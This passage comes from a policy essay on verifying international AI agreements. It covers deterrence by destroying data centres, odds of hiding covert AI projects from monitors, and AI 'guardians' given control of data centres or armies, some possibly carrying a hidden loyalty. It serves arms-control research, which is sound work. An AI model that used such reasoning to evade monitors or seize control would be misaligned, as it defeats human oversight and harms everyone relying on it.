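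Forethought doubts that monitors could be both quick and reliable when a violator might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the equipment. It also doubts that they could destroy the data centres fast enough. A violator could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, fly in troops to defend the site, or copy the new model elsewhere before the site was bombed. An arrangement among three powers would be harder, since the United States would have to trust China to destroy any European data centres beyond American reach.

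The main problem it identifies is that nobody would order the attack. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first, knowing that the other will fire back. Here, the same fear of retaliation would protect a country that cheated. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, and the plan would also require it to destroy chip factories and robot industries so that nobody could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, those targets could make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's figures for 2040, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive.

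Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat credible. But at the 5% false-alarm rate used above, applied once a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 40%, and a single one would wreck the world's economy. The trigger would have to be far more accurate than anything yet demonstrated in this field.

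*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that there would be no clear moment to use the switch. Radar can show both Washington and Moscow that missiles are in the air, but an AI violation might be something that a divided panel of experts thinks has probably happened. In the scenario's 2031 example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives way. The critic asks whether the plan is to have regular crises like the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders might also fear that a rival would use the switch for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending less on AI.

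One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much procedure to write down and would gladly adopt a better one. He thought that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of procedure was itself a reason not to sign, because a leader would be accepting a definite danger, a rival able to trigger that destruction, to avoid a vague and uncertain one.

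The same critic objects to the monitoring on privacy grounds. Optical taps would give governments physical access to nearly everything that people and companies asked an AI, and the plan reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no records. The author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. A closed regime would not object to the taps on these grounds, and might welcome an international agreement that required it to record its citizens' conversations.

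Forethought would prefer to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave fewer chips for a violator to seize, but covert projects could obtain the improved software. To reduce leaks, Forethought would tighten security and favour methods that only work on a very large scale. The AI Futures Project has not ruled this approach out. In its list of further work, it describes a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting compute, which it says would be easier to enforce than its current version.

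Open withdrawal may be a bigger risk than cheating. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A government that tires of an agreement can leave openly, so monitors don't need to detect it. The other parties would still need an answer to Iklé's question of how to respond.

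## What changes if the regime never ends?

The full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme became known only as the Soviet Union weakened and fell. Syria is a newer example. In 2013 Bashar al-Assad's government joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, declared a stockpile and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversee its destruction. The inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete, but they could not resolve those doubts while Assad ruled.

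Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that its staff and Syria's interim authorities had found a cache of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

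### What outsiders lose

These discoveries came too late to prevent the harm. International investigators had already blamed Assad's government for a sarin attack in 2017, three years after his declared stockpile left the country. A regime's permanence therefore makes little difference to whether others catch a particular violation in time, because they could seldom count on the regime collapsing soon enough.

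Monitors find out how good their methods are by comparing what they suspected with what the archives later reveal. If the regime never ends and its archives never open, Katz's objection about undiscovered violations has no answer, and monitors might repeat the same mistake for fifty years.

Permanence also changes how officials behave. Officials who think the government may fall have a reason to keep copies of documents, in case a new government wants evidence or a scapegoat. They lose that reason if they expect the regime to last forever, because they then have only the present security service to worry about.

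The collapse of a regime can also be dangerous. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) describes sites coming to light while control of the country was still uncertain, and Arab News raised the possibility that remaining stockpiles could fall into the wrong hands. The same could happen to the weights of a secret AI model, which would be much easier to carry away than a bomb.

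### Ten years and thirty years

If monitors have the same chance *p* each year of finding a hidden project, the share of projects that stay secret for *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. The last column of the table adds a 3% yearly chance that the regime falls, on the assumption that its fall would reveal every hidden project.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still secret after 10 years | Still secret after 30 years | After 30 years, if the regime can also fall |
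|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 22% |

Whether the regime ends hardly matters if monitoring is good, because monitors will probably find a secret project anyway. If monitoring is poor, a regime that never ends raises the share of projects still secret after thirty years from 22% to 55%. The true effect is probably smaller, since a regime's collapse doesn't always expose all its secrets. Russia's military biological laboratories, for example, stayed closed after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

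A constant rate is also doubtful, because some projects are easier to find than others and the easy ones tend to be found first. Suppose half of all projects have a 10% yearly chance of discovery and half have 2%. After thirty years, 29% are still secret, almost twice as many as if every project had the average chance of 6%. About 93% of those still secret are the harder ones to find. Thirty years without a discovery is therefore good evidence that no easily found project exists, but much weaker evidence that no well-hidden one does.

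A covert AI project becomes easier to find in some ways as it gets older. Foreign governments keep their satellite photographs, so a better analysis program could find in 2045 what analysts missed in 2030. The project also has to replace its chips. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, older generations of AI chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. A covert project on that schedule would replace its chips seven times in thirty years. If each replacement carried a 10% risk of exposure, just under half of such projects would stay secret. A project could keep its chips longer, but it would fall behind. A regime with its own chip factories could replace them at less risk.

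A project can also become harder to find over time. The builders retire and die, and AI can take over the jobs of others who knew about it. The regime can study how others were caught. It might also finish the project, leaving a model on a few servers and no more construction or hiring for anyone to notice. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10% a year for the first five years, 5% a year for the next five, and keeps halving every five years. More than a third of projects would then never be discovered, however long monitors looked.

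### A race between hiding and finding

No one has modelled the race between hiding and detecting AI projects over decades, but Allison and Herzog (2025) simulated a similar race for nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, they examined whether AI might help states hide a bomb programme faster than it helps others find one.

In the model, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with a score of 20. Concealment rises smoothly, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and levels off at 120. Detection depends on governments, which tend to act after a crisis, so it improves in jumps of 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. If the scores are equal, monitors have about an even chance of catching an attempt. That chance never drops below 10%, however high concealment rises.

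In the model, a state somewhere in the world secretly tries to build a bomb about once every twenty years. In one variant, more states try when concealment is far ahead of detection, making attempts up to four times as frequent. In another, governments make three large early improvements to detection, totalling 32 points. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

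| How fast concealment doubles at first | Ordinary detection | Large early improvements | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Large improvements, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early spending on detection almost eliminates the risk if AI improves slowly but barely reduces it if AI improves very fast, unless the lead also tempts more states. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

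Allison and Herzog describe their model as a way of organising the problem, not a forecast, and its numbers warrant caution. The rate of attempts is based partly on secret programmes discovered since 1991, so it leaves out any that were never found. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6%.

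That minimum matters more when the regime is permanent. In the model, monitors get one chance to catch each attempt, but a covert AI project might run for decades. If monitors had a 10% chance every year, they would find 96% of projects within thirty years, so even a small chance of detection is very useful if it is dependable and permanent.

The results also change after the simulation's ten years, because concealment stops rising at 120 and detection has no cap. If governments repeated the three large improvements every decade, detection would overtake concealment in year 21 even in the fastest case. With ordinary improvements, it would take until year 77. The cap represents physical limits, such as the need to produce uranium or plutonium, that don't apply to a covert AI project. Such a project does need chips and electricity, but better algorithms keep reducing how much it needs.

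Monitors may not have thirty years, because an agreement can end long before the regime does. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A's deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, equivalent to about 6% a year. If monitors had a 2% chance each year of finding a covert project, they would have about a one-in-four chance of finding it before the deal failed. At 10% a year, the chance would be a little over 60%.

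### Would a patient ruler comply?

Game theorists have a standard argument that rulers who expect to stay in power longer are more likely to keep agreements. When two players expect to interact many times, each can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later, but this threat deters only a player who cares about the future. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 unit a year to a ruler, and cheating would bring a one-time gain of 30 units but end the agreement. A ruler who expects ten more years in power would cheat, because he would lose only 10 units, while one who expects a hundred more years would lose 100 and so would comply.

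This is a fair description of many trade disputes, but the prize in AI might not be a single payment. If a secret model gave the regime lasting dominance, worth 4 units a year, the prize would grow with the ruler's time horizon, just as the value of the agreement does. Successful cheating would be worth 40 to the short-lived ruler, compared with 10 for the agreement, and 400 to the long-lived one, compared with 100. If failure left them with nothing, both would cheat once the chance of success passed 25%. The result from repeated games depends on the victim being able to retaliate in a later round, and a decisive lead in AI might prevent that.

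A ruler's patience affects when he would break out of the agreement. Suppose the chance of a successful breakout starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points a year while the regime stockpiles chips and trains engineers. A ruler who expects to lose power within five years doesn't expect to be in office when the chance reaches 25%. One who expects to rule indefinitely can honour the agreement for a decade, build a good reputation, and break out once it does. His early compliance would look the same whether he meant to keep the agreement or was waiting to break it.

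Other governments therefore need to keep his chance of success from rising, which they can do by limiting the stockpile or by improving their own position at least as fast. Deterrence by sabotage may help less. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that it depends on seeing what a rival is doing, and a regime that prepares slowly makes few sudden changes for its rivals to see.

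Fear can also make a lasting regime impatient. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reconstructs the sabotage theory with a first premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A regime that expected to last forever would have even more to lose. If it thought its rivals were cheating, or that the next American president would leave the deal, it might break the deal early to avoid coming second. Elections make this worse, because long-term cooperation requires each side to expect the other to last, and a permanent ruler may have to rely on a promise from a government that will be gone in four years.

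Technological progress also limits how long other governments can wait. If dangerous AI eventually needs only hardware small enough to hide, an agreement will hold only if each government fears that AI enough not to run it, even though the other could run it in secret. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* called this "a significantly higher bar" than the fear needed to sign a deal. A ruler who already relies on AI to stay in power might be that afraid, or he might have grown used to AI that obeys him.

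### Counting before the doors close

Syria's 2013 chemical weapons declaration came from a government that was already closed, so inspectors had to start from whatever Assad chose to list. An inventory made while a country is still fairly open can draw on suppliers' records, local journalists and employees who are free to talk.

The early count reduces the error in every later estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips in China at the end of 2025 had a range of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a closed state then made a million H100-equivalents a year, and outsiders consistently underestimated its output by 10%. After five years, they would have missed 500,000 H100-equivalents. Without an early count, the uncertainty about the starting stock could raise their total error to as much as 1.8 million.

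But a list of chips loses its value as those chips wear out. By the tenth year, hardly any of the chips on it would still matter, and nearly all the uncertainty would come from new production. The early inventory should therefore also cover longer-lasting things, especially chip factories and the machines inside them. The number of lithography machines in a factory limits how many wafers it can print a year, so knowing that number puts a ceiling on hidden production for as long as the regime can't get more machines. Inspectors could also record how much power and cooling an ordinary data centre uses, as a baseline for later analysts.

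China is at roughly this stage, because its chip industry still leaves some foreign records, but fewer each year.

A government that refuses to show anyone its inventory today could commit to one by writing the list, adding a long random number, and publishing only a hash of the result, which reveals nothing about the contents. If it later joined an agreement, it could hand over the list and the number, and others could check that nobody had altered the list. The government could lie in the list, but it would have to choose its lie years before it knew what evidence the others would collect. North Korea's false account of its plutonium failed because the country did not anticipate what laboratory analysis would show.

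### Promises that machines keep

Some people hope that AI could make a regime's promises as durable as the regime. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that AI could make institutions last. It covers what would be technically possible once AI can do everything people can, and assumes that developers can make such AI reliably pursue the goals they give it.

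Human institutions drift because their members die, and successors reinterpret the rules or stop caring about them. Error-correcting copies can preserve a digital text exactly, and an AI system that understood what the founders meant could be preserved in the same way. If one copy began to behave oddly, others could compare it with the original and restore it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution built like this could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it was powerful enough to defend itself against everyone else.

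That proviso makes the argument apply better to a regime than to a treaty. A regime could give its AI systems control of the police and army within its own borders, and nobody there could resist them. The parties to an arms agreement are rivals, and each keeps the means to break it. To make the treaty as stable as the regime, they would have to give the AI that guards it more power than any of them had.

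Plan A proposes something close to this for around 2040. Once people are very certain that the AI systems are trustworthy, governments would hand them what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". Elected or unelected leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse if a leader ordered a launch for no reason. By then, expert-level AI would have spent years helping researchers check that the systems could be trusted, and a closed state that wanted to bind itself sooner would not have that help.

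Suppose the regime put an AI guardian in charge of assigning work to all its data centres, with instructions to reject any job that broke the agreement. Foreign inspectors could test the guardian before it started, though they might miss a hidden loyalty. They could then use hashes and recomputation to check that the same model was still running. It would be harder to confirm that the guardian controlled every data centre, since the regime might have some that it had never connected to the guardian.

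The regime could also switch the guardian off and load a different model, since it owns the building and the electricity supply. Governments could require a foreign key to restart the chips, but then the key would enforce the agreement and the guardian would add little. Alternatively, the guardian could control enough of the army to protect itself. The ruler could not easily remove it then, but he would have given up the power he built the system to keep, and his neighbours would have to trust an armed AI they did not command.

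In a weaker but more believable arrangement, the guardian would send its foreign counterparts a signed message every hour, and the messages would stop if anyone tampered with the guardian. This would warn of a breakout that used the declared chips, but would not prevent it. The regime would also need a way to update the guardian as algorithms improve. Any procedure for approving updates could also be used to replace the guardian gradually, so foreign inspectors would have to test each new version as carefully as the first.

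### Agreements that need less trust

If these commitments fail, governments can still agree on ones that are less important or easier to observe from outside. They could limit the number of very large data centres, whatever the computers inside are for. Other governments can count these by satellite without the host's help, as they did with missile silos. The 1963 test ban, which covered only explosions that others could detect from outside, has outlasted the Soviet government that signed it.

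Unlike silos, data centers can fit more computing power into the same number of megawatts every few years. At the rates given earlier, a 100-megawatt site holds about 55,000 H100-equivalents with the chips used at Ulanqab, but would hold about 770,000 with Nvidia's Rubin chips. A limit in megawatts would therefore have to be lowered over time, and the parties should agree on the schedule at the start, since a permanent regime can delay renegotiation indefinitely.

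Incident notices require even less trust, and they become more useful over time. Foreign governments will learn of some incidents independently, for example when an AI system damages computers abroad. If they learn of twenty this way over a decade and the regime had reported eighteen of them, they have some evidence that it is honest in other cases. But this record would cover accidents, and a regime might report those faithfully while hiding a deliberate violation.

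Placing chips where the other side could destroy them, as in Plan A's exchange of data centres, offers firmer protection. An AI-entrenched regime might accept this for a commercial data centre, even if it refused for its police systems. Because chips age, the regime would have to keep sending new ones. If it stopped while its factories at home were still making plenty of chips, its rivals would have an early sign that it no longer valued the ones they could destroy.

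Defences don't require the regime's consent. Governments can protect their own model weights from theft, which takes away a covert project's best shortcut. They can repair software faster than an attacker can exploit it, keep military command systems off public networks, and stockpile protective equipment against engineered diseases. Each measure reduces what the regime could gain by cheating, so it helps even if monitoring misses the cheating, and it stays in place if the agreement collapses. But defenders can prepare only for attacks they can imagine, and a superintelligent system might find others. Defences therefore work better against a regime that is a few months ahead than against one that has secretly been ahead for ten years.
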